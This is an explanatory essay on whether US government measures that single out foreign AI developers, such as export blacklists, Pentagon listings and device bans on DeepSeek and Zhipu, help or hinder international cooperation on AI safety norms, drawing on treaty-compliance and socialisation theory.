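# Whether singling out AI developers as exceptional threats helps or hinders international cooperation on norms

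## What does singling out an AI developer mean?

A frontier developer is a company or institute that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in China. Governments and developers have spent several years trying to agree on norms for building these models. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, whether or not it is backed by law, such as the expectation that a developer will test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A standard is a narrower concept, meaning a written technical or procedural specification that a recognised body has agreed.

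Some of the same governments regard particular developers as threats. They worry that a foreign company's models will help a rival army, or that its chatbot will send officials' data abroad. A government can respond with ordinary treatment, which means applying the same rules, procedures and penalties to the developer as to others of its kind. A privacy regulator does this when it fines a foreign chatbot company under the law it uses against everyone else. The government can instead use exceptional treatment, which means aiming measures at the developer by name and leaving comparable companies alone. A designation is a form of exceptional treatment in which a formal act names the organisation as a security threat and has legal consequences.

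Deciding whether to single out a developer resembles an older choice in foreign policy between engagement and containment. Engagement tries to change an actor's conduct through contact, inclusion and exchange. Containment limits its power by denying it technology, markets or membership. Ordinary treatment leaves more room for engagement, and designations usually serve containment, but a government can blacklist a company and still negotiate with its home government. People disagree about which approach makes developers and their governments more likely to adopt, follow and enforce shared norms.

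### The instruments, from mildest to harshest

American law and practice offer a ladder of measures, and US agencies have used most of its rungs against Chinese AI developers.

The lowest level is public accusation. Any official can make one, and it changes nobody's legal position. It damages the developer's reputation, and how much depends on who believes it. In 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain advanced American chips through shell companies in South-east Asia. When Reuters mentioned the accusation again a year later, in a report published by The Straits Times as *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), DeepSeek was still not on the main trade blacklist, so American firms could go on selling it whatever the general export rules allowed. Competitors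 also make accusations. Anthropic said in 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories had run a campaign to extract capabilities from its Claude models.

A ban on government devices has legal force but a limited reach. On 20 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered the removal of DeepSeek's products from all federal civilian IT systems and purchasing, ten months after a similar order for the intelligence agencies. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), the department reasoned that the chatbot could send officials' personal data to servers in China, where the Chinese government may lawfully read it. The order covers more than devices. Federal vendors must keep DeepSeek out of their own operations, and the ban includes tools that other companies have built on DeepSeek's open-source code. A business with no federal customers can still use the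 models, and DeepSeek can still buy American goods. The order is a very clear case of exceptional treatment because it applies to DeepSeek alone, although, as Steptoe points out, the argument about servers in China could apply equally to other developers based there.

The 1260H list, named after a section of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, is the Defense Department's list of companies it considers Chinese military companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Defense must publish the list every year until the end of 2030. The Deputy Secretary made the determinations for the June 2026 edition, which added 65 entities. That same month, the Pentagon accused Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's largest AI developers, of supporting the Chinese military, according to The Business Times'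 *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

For most of its existence, the list had little direct legal effect. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls the section "principally a disclosure mandate". Since 30 June 2026, however, the Defense Department may not sign, renew or extend contracts with listed companies, and from 2027 the ban will also cover indirect purchases, according to Federal News Network's *DoD issues guidance as ban on Chinese companies takes effect* (2026). Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) expects the direct ban to have a limited immediate effect, given the kind of company on the list. Mondaq's *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List* stresses that this is not a sanctions list and that Americans may still trade with the companies on it. Companies can challenge their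 listing in court, but judges generally defer to the agency, and the department had won its cases up to June 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

The Entity List, the trade blacklist that DeepSeek had so far avoided, matters most for AI because it covers chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes it, and a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides by majority vote whom to add. Anyone sending a listed company goods, software or technology under US export jurisdiction needs a licence if the company's entry covers the item. An entry may cover only a few kinds of item or all items under that jurisdiction.

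Each entry also states how officials will judge licence applications, most commonly with a "presumption of denial". A supplier may still apply, but officials will refuse unless the applicant gives them reason not to, and in practice this comes close to a ban. For some listed companies, the regulation prescribes a more lenient case-by-case review, with no presumption either way, when the items support telecoms equipment below the 5G level.

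On 16 January 2025 BIS applied the strict version to Zhipu, adding ten of the group's companies to the Entity List with a licence requirement for all items under BIS jurisdiction and a presumption of denial. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) took effect on the day of publication, because export control law exempts such rules from the usual duty to give notice and invite comment. The listing therefore differed from an ordinary new regulation in procedure as well as penalty, since companies can normally comment on a regulation while it is still a draft.

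The Entity List allows more than the word "blacklist" implies. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) explains that American companies may buy from a listed organisation, and that the bureau has no jurisdiction over imports. Bank transfers remain lawful unless they are connected to an unlawful transaction. Joint research also falls outside the licensing rules if it is "fundamental research", whose results and methods the partners are free to publish. But BIS treats every transaction with a listed organisation as a red flag and advises caution, so nervous company lawyers may well block lawful dealings.

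The most severe listing is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN) List, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains, mostly under emergency economic powers. The Entity List restricts what a company can receive, whereas an SDN listing cuts off nearly all dealings with it. Americans may not transact with a listed company and must block, or freeze, any of its property that they hold. OFAC explains that the company keeps legal title to blocked property but cannot use or transfer it. The same restrictions apply automatically to any firm at least half owned by blocked persons. Foreigners also have reason to avoid a listed company, because most sanctions programmes allow OFAC to sanction those who give a blocked person material support.

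OFAC can license particular transactions, and some programmes exempt personal communications and informational materials, but an AI developer's loss would still be almost total. OFAC has no separate regime for AI, and according to Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026), the existing rules can cover cloud computing, technical support, model customisation and API access to models. Without a licence or an exemption, an American cloud company could not rent servers to an SDN-listed developer, and an American laboratory could not pay for access to the developer's models to test them, which would make outside testing harder.

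The US government cannot use these two lists against all developers alike. BIS is not allowed to put a US person on the Entity List, and OFAC describes its sanctions as a way to change the behaviour of foreign persons. The most severe measures therefore fall on foreign companies, which is partly why foreign governments see them as directed at themselves.

### Identity, conduct and capability

A measure can apply to a developer because of who the developer is (an identity-based criterion), what it has done (conduct-based), or how powerful its models are (capability-based). The choice of criterion is separate from how harsh the measure is and whether it names anyone.

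The 1260H list is identity-based. A company qualifies if it is affiliated with Chinese military, security or industrial policy organisations and has some operation in the United States, whether or not it has done anything wrong. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* includes a conduct-based ground for listing, which is obstructing an end-use check (an inspection to see where American goods went) by refusing access, giving false answers or stalling. A capability-based rule would require every developer whose models pass a stated capability threshold to test them for dangerous uses before release, wherever the developer is headquartered.

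Real measures blur these categories. The same regulation lets BIS act where a host government keeps blocking inspections, so a company can be listed for reasons outside its control. Zhipu's entry is also mixed. The stated ground is that the companies advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research", which is worded as a finding about conduct. But the notice gives no specific act that Zhipu could stop, short of giving up advanced AI research, and for a frontier developer that amounts to closing down. Such a criterion works more like one based on identity or capability, and it gives the developer less to respond to than a rule about obstructing inspectors would.

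A rule can also be severe without singling out a developer. On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips, to stop Chinese companies and others from renting chips abroad that they could not import. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give companies from a group of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is small for a company that trains frontier models. The rule could hurt a Chinese developer more than a ban from government devices would, but it applies to every developer with a headquarters or ultimate parent in those countries.

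Under the definition above, this is not exceptional treatment of a developer, but it is plainly based on identity, and Chinese companies have grounds for saying that it singles out their country. The law still treats a company listed by name differently. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exception for US companies. Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in the region, was put on the Entity List by BIS a week later. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that it now also faces a presumption of denial, so it can expect to be refused the licences that its neighbours need only apply for.

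### What counts as cooperation

"Cooperation" covers at least four outcomes, and arguments about sanctions often shift between them. A developer or government may take part in talks, by attending a summit or joining a standards committee. It may make commitments, and it may keep them. It may also disclose information, such as test results or accident reports, whether or not it promised to.

These forms of cooperation can vary separately because they demand different amounts from a developer and different people control them. A developer can sit on a committee only if the committee admits it, but it can publish test results on its own website without an invitation. Signing a pledge is easy, particularly if the pledge is vague. Keeping it may mean delaying a profitable model, and outsiders can tell whether the developer kept it only if the pledge was specific and somebody can check. Anyone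 who judged cooperation only by attendance would rate a firm that goes to every meeting and breaks its promises above one that is shut out but publishes thorough safety tests.

Neither the 1260H list nor the Entity List forbids a company from signing a safety pledge, running tests or publishing the results. If a listing reduces disclosure, it must do so indirectly, through resentment, the caution of foreign partners or pressure from the home government. The text of the law therefore can't settle how a designation affects each outcome, which requires evidence about behaviour.

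A company's response to being listed is weak evidence of its safety practices. When BIS listed Zhipu, the company said it had always promoted AI development with the highest safety standards and with principles of fairness and transparency, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*. This shows that Zhipu still wanted to be seen as responsible, but not what tests it ran before the listing or whether it ran more or fewer afterwards.

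### Denying capability and changing conduct

Governments give two reasons for these measures and seldom distinguish between them. One is to limit what a developer can do by denying it chips, software or money. The other is to make the developer behave differently.

The stated purposes vary by agency and occasion. The Treasury's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) presents sanctions as a tool for bringing about "a positive change in behavior". When BIS listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other Chinese organisations in March 2025, its stated aim was to restrict the Chinese Communist Party's capability to develop high-performance computing, quantum technologies and hypersonic weapons (TechRepublic, *China's AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*). The head of the bureau said the aim was to prevent the misuse of American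 technology (Space Daily, *US imposes trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China*). Neither statement contained a request to the academy. However, the regulation behind the Entity List allows BIS to remove a company that has given up the activity in question, so the law gives listed companies an incentive to change even where officials speak only of denying them technology.

The two aims call for different evidence. Judging denial requires evidence about chips, computing power and evasion. After the United States restricted Sugon, a Chinese server maker, in 2019, Sugon's leaders formed a new company, Nettrix, with Sugon's technology and customers. Nettrix kept trading until BIS listed it too in 2025. This is strong evidence against the earlier listing's effectiveness as denial, but it is not evidence of whether any developer tested its models more carefully. Judging a change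 of conduct requires comparing the four outcomes before and after, and asking what else might have changed them.

Denying a developer chips could make norms unnecessary if the denial were complete, because a developer without chips cannot build a dangerous model. Where denial is partial, the developer goes on releasing models, and its habits of testing and disclosure still matter to everyone else. Whether exceptional treatment helps or hinders cooperation depends on how it affects those habits and the governments behind the developers. A listing that set a company back years in computing power could still fail to change its conduct if it also ended the company's contact with foreign safety researchers. A listing could also fail as denial. Zhipu said that it had all the core technology it needed and that the listing would not significantly affect its business. Companies in its position have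 every reason to say so, but if it was true, the listing achieved little denial, and its effect on Zhipu's conduct remains an open question.

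## Why might sanctions make a developer comply?

The main theoretical reason to expect sanctions to improve a developer's conduct comes from a dispute about treaties. In the early 1990s the managerial school, a loose group of political scientists and lawyers, observed that states mostly keep their international agreements even though they are rarely punished for breaking them, and concluded that punishment matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that states mostly comply but rejected that conclusion. They argued for the enforcement view of compliance, which holds that states have a good record because they mostly sign agreements that require little of them.

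### Easy agreements and deep ones

Their analogy concerns a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that cut nothing. She counts about the same small number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom put great effort into negotiating rules they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that the rules were easy to follow.

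Downs and colleagues call the missing variable depth, meaning how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. AI norms also vary in depth. A promise to publish a safety policy is shallow if the developer has already written one, while a promise to hold back a profitable model until outside testers approve it could be very deep. If every developer published its policy without the threat of sanctions, that would be poor evidence that they would also hold back a model without it.

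A model of two trading states shows why treaties that require larger changes need stronger punishments. Without a treaty, each state would charge a tariff of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. A state that catches the other cheating can suspend the treaty for a set number of periods. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent suspension cannot protect a cut of more than 37.19 per cent.

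Those figures depend on the payoffs that the authors assumed and on an interest rate of 5 per cent. Their test for an adequate punishment is more general. The violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gains from the violation. The punishment need not match the harm to the victim or be fair.

The evidence comes from a set of prominent cases, which are admittedly not typical. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms treaty of the 1970s, let the two sides increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent, so keeping it would have taken little restraint. In trade, penalties grew as the rules became stricter. GATT members had used authorised retaliation only once, and the World Trade Organization then made authorisation almost automatic. The Mediterranean Plan against pollution had no enforcement mechanism even for its minimal targets, and pollution rose.

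Oil tankers offer a closer comparison with a technical safety norm. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit or more. Regulators then began to require separate ballast tanks. Ports could detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance with the equipment rule became almost perfect. The heavier penalty only partly explains this, because inspectors can also check a ship's tanks in port far more easily than its discharges at sea. Downs and colleagues think that visibility and punishment were both necessary. The penalty also gave operators a good reason to fit the tanks, because they could expect that ships that had them would be allowed to sail.

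Some cases fit the theory badly. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a category of weapons in Europe, and START cut the warheads it covered by 40 per cent, yet neither had provisions for enforcement. The authors reply that the Soviet system was ending, so these agreements may have been shallower than they looked. That is reasonable, but it exposes a weakness in the theory. Judging an agreement's depth always requires a guess about what states would have done without it, and a determined defender can adjust that guess to make almost any case fit.

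They concede even more by crediting new technology, changing prices, domestic transitions and new ideas with doing more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They argue for punishment partly on the practical grounds that policymakers know something about how penalties work but very little about how to change another state's preferences.

### Cooperation that has to be earned

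A government that accepts the enforcement view could exclude a partner it expects to cheat. A smaller club whose members rarely cheat can set stricter rules and enforce them. Downs and colleagues raise this option but do not settle whether the gain is worth the lost membership. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, take a harder line on AI safety talks with Beijing. They write that cooperation "should be earned, not assumed".

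They predict that Beijing will offer supposed cooperation on AI safety in return for easier access to American technology and data. It would then help write agreements that make American companies less competitive, break those agreements, and demand further concessions for complying in future. On this view, export controls are leverage, and a government that relaxes them to get talks started gives up leverage before it receives any cooperation.

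De la Bruyère and Picarsic cite earlier disappointments with China as evidence. A 2006 agreement put a reactor from the American company Westinghouse at the centre of China's nuclear power programme. Over the next decade, entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical data from Westinghouse, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. China also says that it observes UN sanctions on North Korea, but in 2022 the G7, the EU and three other countries asked it, without success, to stop helping sanctioned petroleum products reach the country. They also cite China's secrecy in the early weeks of COVID-19 and its new coal plants.

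The Westinghouse case is a good reason to be careful about sharing technology, but it is weak evidence about whether a Chinese developer would obey a testing rule. The North Korea case is more relevant because Beijing had voted for some of the sanctions in question. The coal example includes no specific pledge that the new plants broke. The list also omits any agreement that China has kept, so it can't show how often China cheats.

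The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), another American think tank, extends the complaint to trade. NIPP (2026) says that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its national power to stop other countries from enforcing China's obligations. If that is right, writing penalties into an AI agreement would not be enough, because China could prevent its partners from imposing them.

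"Earned" implies a condition that Beijing could meet, but de la Bruyère and Picarsic don't set one. They want "democratic, market actors" to decide global AI norms, and a Chinese developer cannot become one by testing its models more thoroughly. If the condition is better conduct, Washington can use sanctions to get it, by easing them in stages as inspectors confirm each change. The prediction that Beijing would trade safety cooperation for technology suggests that such a bargain is possible, since it implies that Beijing values the access. But if Beijing would have to change its political system, the sanctions are containment, and developers have nothing to gain from complying.

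### Sanctions in proposals to restrain AI

Researchers who want governments to limit AI development also rely on sanctions, though they often discuss them in only a sentence or two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs. If a state or group kept working towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project. Members could also use sanctions to push reluctant states to join, and would use export controls to keep advanced chips from states that stayed out.

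Other proposals tie the penalty more closely to computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) models its regime on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and suggests revoking the computing licences of actors that exceed agreed limits, or restricting their trade. The Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would restrict non-participating states' access to the most advanced chips, making access a reward for joining.

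Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if penalties leave a developer worse off for breaking an agreement than for keeping it, a cautious developer has a competitive advantage over a reckless one. They expect enforcement would have to be very strong, because a country that raced ahead might hope for a decisive strategic advantage. They acknowledge that few concrete proposals exist, and offer severe economic sanctions as a baseline from other fields. Their argument leaves open whether the kind of sanctions governments actually impose would be strong enough.

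Governments might also fail to carry out their threats. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that a regime of restraint probably needs credible deterrence, including military force in extreme cases, and that leaders might be unwilling to commit to it. He answers that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to act against others. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, plans for a less favourable case in which great powers face only minor material penalties and comply mainly to protect their reputations. Sanctions may therefore be least useful against great powers, which matter most to an AI agreement.

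Other states could also retaliate against a violation by no longer complying or allowing verification themselves, which *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes as the likely response. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out when such a threat would be enough to deter cheating. Two countries agree to pause frontier development, and if one secretly resumes and the other finds out in time, both end up racing. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered and 1.0 from an open race. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is then enough to make cheating no better than complying, because 0.32 × 1.0 plus 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

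The threat in Gan's example is credible because a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 if it restarts and only 0.6 if it stays paused. A government imposing sanctions may face a less attractive choice, since blocking exports costs its own companies sales and may not restore its lost advantage. Computing power also keeps growing during the pause, so the time a cheating follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years. A sanction that took a year to hurt would then be too late to stop the follower from catching up. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the 32 per cent is not an estimate for any real agreement.

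In nearly all these proposals, the target can avoid the penalty by joining the agreement or obeying it. Existing American lists rarely offer as clear a way out, as Zhipu's entry illustrates. The proposals therefore support penalties that depend on conduct, but give little support to designations that a developer can't avoid by behaving well.

### When does complying pay?

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to follow a norm such as testing before release. Complying would cost it *c*, and being listed would cost it *L*. It estimates its chance of being listed as *q<sub>n</sub>* if it does not comply and *q<sub>c</sub>* if it does.

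If the developer ignores the norm, its expected loss is *q<sub>n</sub>* × *L*. If it complies, it pays *c* but still faces an expected loss of *q<sub>c</sub>* × *L*. A developer that cares only about these costs will comply when

(*q<sub>n</sub>* − *q<sub>c</sub>*) × *L* > *c*.

The left side is the expected loss the developer avoids by complying. Three cases give different results when the cost of complying is fixed at 10.

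| Case | *q<sub>n</sub>* | *q<sub>c</sub>* | *L* | Loss avoided by complying | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct makes a large difference | 0.6 | 0.1 | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| Conduct makes almost no difference | 0.6 | 0.55 | 100 | 5 | No |
| Conduct matters, but listing hurts little | 0.6 | 0.1 | 15 | 7.5 | No |

The only input that differs between the first two rows is the chance that a developer is listed despite complying. When complying offers little protection, a harsher listing adds little incentive to comply. Doubling *L* to 200 in the second row raises the avoided loss only to 10, which equals the cost of complying. If developers were equally likely to be listed whether or not they complied, the avoided loss would be zero however harsh the listing was. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) reaches the same result for the problem of stopping participants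 from cheating when they train a shared model on separate data. If harmful and well-behaved actions are equally exposed to penalties, increasing the penalties cannot change which action benefits a participant more.

Models of ordinary regulation usually leave out the risk that a company will be penalised even if it complies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of such a model from Indian data protection law. Complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a violation could bring a fine of 2.5 billion and reputational damage of another 1 billion. If a company that defies the law has a 15 per cent chance of these losses, its expected loss is 525 million, so it complies. It would comply at any chance above 2.9 per cent. But if a company that complied still had a 13 per cent chance of the same losses, complying would reduce its expected loss by only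 70 million rupees, less than the 100 million it costs.

The obvious way to make *q<sub>c</sub>* large is to base sanctions on a developer's identity. A company can test every model it makes and still qualify for the 1260H list. Poor information has a similar effect, because officials can't treat careful and careless developers differently if they can't tell them apart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) connects the shortage of verified rules to blunt measures such as American controls on AI chips, which affect harmless uses as well as the military uses they target. Better verification would expose developers that ignore the norm and clear those that follow it, widening the gap between their chances of being sanctioned.

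The chances in the model are the developer's own beliefs, so officials' intention to spare developers that test their AI models matters only if the developer knows about it and believes it. The third row, where the penalty no longer deters, could describe a developer that has found other suppliers or obtained help from its government. Once a listing has taken effect, the developer has reason to comply only if it believes that complying makes removal more likely.

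### Politics, government orders and onlookers

In the model, the developer makes its own decision, which may be wrong for a company whose government treats AI as a strategic industry. If Beijing forbade a developer to give test results to foreigners, the developer would weigh an American listing against punishment at home, which could be much worse. Beijing could also order a company to comply when it would have preferred to refuse. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* discusses the work of the political scientist William Norris, who observes that firms carry out transactions while states create incentives for them. Whether a listing works may therefore depend on how much the developer's government minds the loss.

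Domestic politics also affects the government making the threat. Downs and colleagues argue that leaders prefer trade penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when an important interest group demands protection. American officials deciding whether to restrict chip sales could face similar pressure from chipmakers. After the Washington Naval Treaty of the early 1920s, domestic politics discouraged the United States from responding effectively even to Japanese violations it knew about. A developer that expects the same hesitation will estimate *q<sub>n</sub>* at well below the level the law suggests.

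The effect on other developers may matter more than either of these. A listing that fails to change its target can still be worthwhile if it persuades others to follow the norm. Imagine a second developer with the same costs as before, which puts its chance of being listed at 0.15 if it ignores the norm and 0.10 if it complies. Complying avoids an expected loss of 5 but costs 10, so it doesn't comply. Then it sees a government list a rival that refused to test its models. If it now puts its chance of being listed for ignoring the norm at 0.40, complying avoids an expected loss of 30, and it starts testing.

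That result depends on why the onlooker thinks the government listed its rival. If it thinks the rival was listed for being Chinese and successful, it may raise both chances by the same amount, to 0.40 and 0.35. Complying then still avoids a loss of 5, so the listing gives the onlooker no added reason to comply.

Punishment can also reassure developers that already comply. Downs and colleagues describe international fisheries commissions whose member states saw little reason to make their own fishermen obey rules that other states would probably ignore. A developer that delays a release for testing has a similar grievance if its competitors skip the tests and take its customers. Punishing one of those competitors could persuade the developer to keep testing, even if the competitor still skipped the tests.

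Deterring other developers can justify a listing that failed to change its target's behaviour, but this defence is easy to claim because almost any failed listing might have deterred someone. Anyone who relies on it needs evidence that unlisted developers began to test or disclose more after the listing, and that they did so because their competitor was listed.

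## Why might sanctions drive a developer away from shared norms?

A developer might break a norm without choosing to, either because the rule was unclear or because it employed nobody who could run the required tests. The enforcement view leaves out these cases. A sanction would solve neither problem, and it could make the second worse by scaring away foreign specialists who might have helped.

### Unclear rules and weak capacity

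The managerial school considers failures of this kind the most common. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, made its case more cautiously than their critics suggest. They said that nobody can measure how often states keep their agreements, since it is hard to know, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They assumed that states are generally willing to comply, and explained why this is plausible. A government can refuse to sign a treaty that goes against its interests. After it signs, its officials mostly follow the rule by routine, because recalculating the costs and benefits each time would take up scarce staff time, and an official who wants to break the rule openly has to persuade the others.

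If states rarely breach agreements deliberately, their frequent failures to comply must have other causes. Chayes and Chayes point to ambiguous language, weak capacity and the time that large changes take. The GATT's trade rules were ambiguous in this way. They prohibited import quotas, so American lawyers in the Nixon years devised an arrangement in which Japanese steelmakers "volunteered" to limit their sales, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that broke the rules. Weak capacity hindered compliance with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. By 1991, only about half the members had fully reported their use of these chemicals. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not comply without technical help.

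The ozone agreements also began with modest demands. Under the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments only had to cooperate on research, information and policy. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required them to halve their use of the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by that date. For Chayes and Chayes, a shallow agreement can lead to a deep one, and punishing members early could stop the process before they take on substantial obligations.

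A norm of testing AI models before release could fail for the same reasons. Its text might not define which abilities are dangerous, a small developer might have no biologists to test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, and a testing programme might take a year to build. Clearer wording, training and shared tests would help with all of these problems. But the argument fits large frontier developers less well, because they can afford to hire testers, and a company that has the staff but skips the tests does so by choice.

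Ambiguity can also hide evasion. In the 1980s the Reagan administration set up a legal unit to check that its tests of space-based missile defences complied with the American-Soviet treaty on anti-ballistic missiles. The unit applied its rules conscientiously but kept them secret. The administration would probably have rejected Soviet tests that relied on limits outsiders couldn't observe. A developer that clears its own models against a private definition of "dangerous" is likewise asking foreign governments to trust limits they can't check.

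The radar station at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia is hard for the managerial school to explain, because most observers thought the Soviet Union had deliberately breached the same treaty by building it. The treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. This one stood 700 kilometres from the Mongolian border and pointed north-east over Siberia. The Soviet Union claimed that it tracked objects in space. The Soviets had earlier put radars up to 400 kilometres from the border, which the treaty arguably allowed, and some people thought that American silence about those had encouraged them to go further.

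Patience can therefore invite a larger breach, but the United States did not abandon the treaty over Krasnoyarsk. It argued with the Soviet government for years and tied the dispute to progress on future arms agreements. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the station. The outcome suggests that pressure within a continuing relationship works better than punishment or help alone, although political change in Moscow may have mattered as much.

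### What officials learn by taking part

Helping people build capacity requires contact with them, which may change what they want as well as what they can do. Johnston (2001), in *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments*, argues that theorists of cooperation neglect socialisation, the process by which members of a group take on its norms. They neglect it partly because outsiders find it hard to observe changes in people's preferences.

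In *Social States* (2008), Johnston looks for such changes among Chinese diplomats between 1980 and 2000. He studies their involvement in the Conference on Disarmament, the nuclear test ban, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and the ASEAN Regional Forum, which discusses Asian security. He distinguishes between mimicking, social influence and persuasion. He concludes that growing social interaction led Chinese officials to accept more constraining arms control commitments.

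An engineer from a Chinese developer who joins an international committee on model testing could go through all three. At first she copies the committee's way of reporting results because she is new and needs a way to take part. Later she reports her company's failed tests too, because the other members' respect depends on it. After a year of discussing results, she may come to believe that the tests catch real dangers and argue for them at home. If the organisers exclude her because her employer is on a blacklist, none of this happens.

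Helping to write rules may strengthen the effect. Chayes and Chayes quote the trade lawyer Robert Hudec, who recalled that early GATT meetings resembled a reunion of the people who had drafted the agreement. Violating their own rules would have embarrassed them personally.

The evidence from China has an obvious weakness, because a government already planning to cooperate would send more diplomats to more meetings anyway. China was also opening its economy in those decades and had other reasons to want good relations. In *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, a review of the book, Olson (2012) notes that Johnston chose China partly because it was a relative novice in international institutions. China has since gained decades of experience and has its own proposals for governing AI, so its officials may have less to learn from a committee and more ability to change it. The engineer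 might also be convinced herself but fail to convince her company, or find that her government has forbidden the disclosures she favours.

Contact could also give away technology. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) proposes a way to limit that risk, based on the example of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from launching a nuclear weapon without authority. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the danger of an accidental or rogue launch. Earlier contact between experts made sharing it easier, while a lack of contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. The commentary infers that American and Chinese AI specialists should get to know each other before they urgently need to cooperate.

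The talks would mostly avoid technical matters. They could cover procedures for managing risk, which abilities should count as red lines, and how to report accidents. Washington might learn something too, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force at the time required some form of incident reporting. The contact could be as modest as attending the same meetings and restating points of agreement.

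RAND gives several reasons for keeping technical safety research out of these talks:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. A developer can use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests or to make it repeat Communist Party ideology.
- A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can double as material for training it to carry them out.
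- Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to a developer that is short of chips.

Even a technique that only improved safety could encourage the Chinese army to rely on AI in riskier settings. American officials similarly feared that Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had better locks for them. Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these techniques anyway, but RAND thinks a delay of even a few months could matter.

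Separating technical from non-technical subjects is sensible, but non-technical talks are better suited to building relationships and making general commitments than to verification. Two governments can agree that no model should help to make a biological weapon, but they will soon need a test to tell whether a model can, and designing that test involves the technical subjects RAND would avoid.

### Accepting, rejecting or reversing the label

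Exclusion also publicly marks a developer as an outsider. In *Stigma Management in International Relations*, Adler-Nissen (2014) applies the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on stigma to states treated as outsiders. The definition she adopts has four parts: a label, a stereotype, a separation of "them" from "us", and a loss of status with discrimination. Calling a state a pariah therefore does not stigmatize it if nobody treats it differently. By that test, a public accusation against an AI developer may be only a label, while an Entity List entry comes much closer to stigma because suppliers and partners begin to avoid the developer.

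Rebecca Adler-Nissen's "Stigma Management in International Relations" describes three ways a state can respond to stigma. It can accept the stigma, admit that it fell short and try to become normal, as Germany did. It can reject the stigma by accepting the norm but denying that it broke it, as Austria did. Or it can treat the label as a source of pride and accuse its accusers, as Cuba did. Zhipu rejected the stigma when it replied to its blacklisting that it had always followed the highest safety standards, which disputed the charge without challenging the norm. That response damages cooperation less than advertising the blacklisting as proof of independence would.

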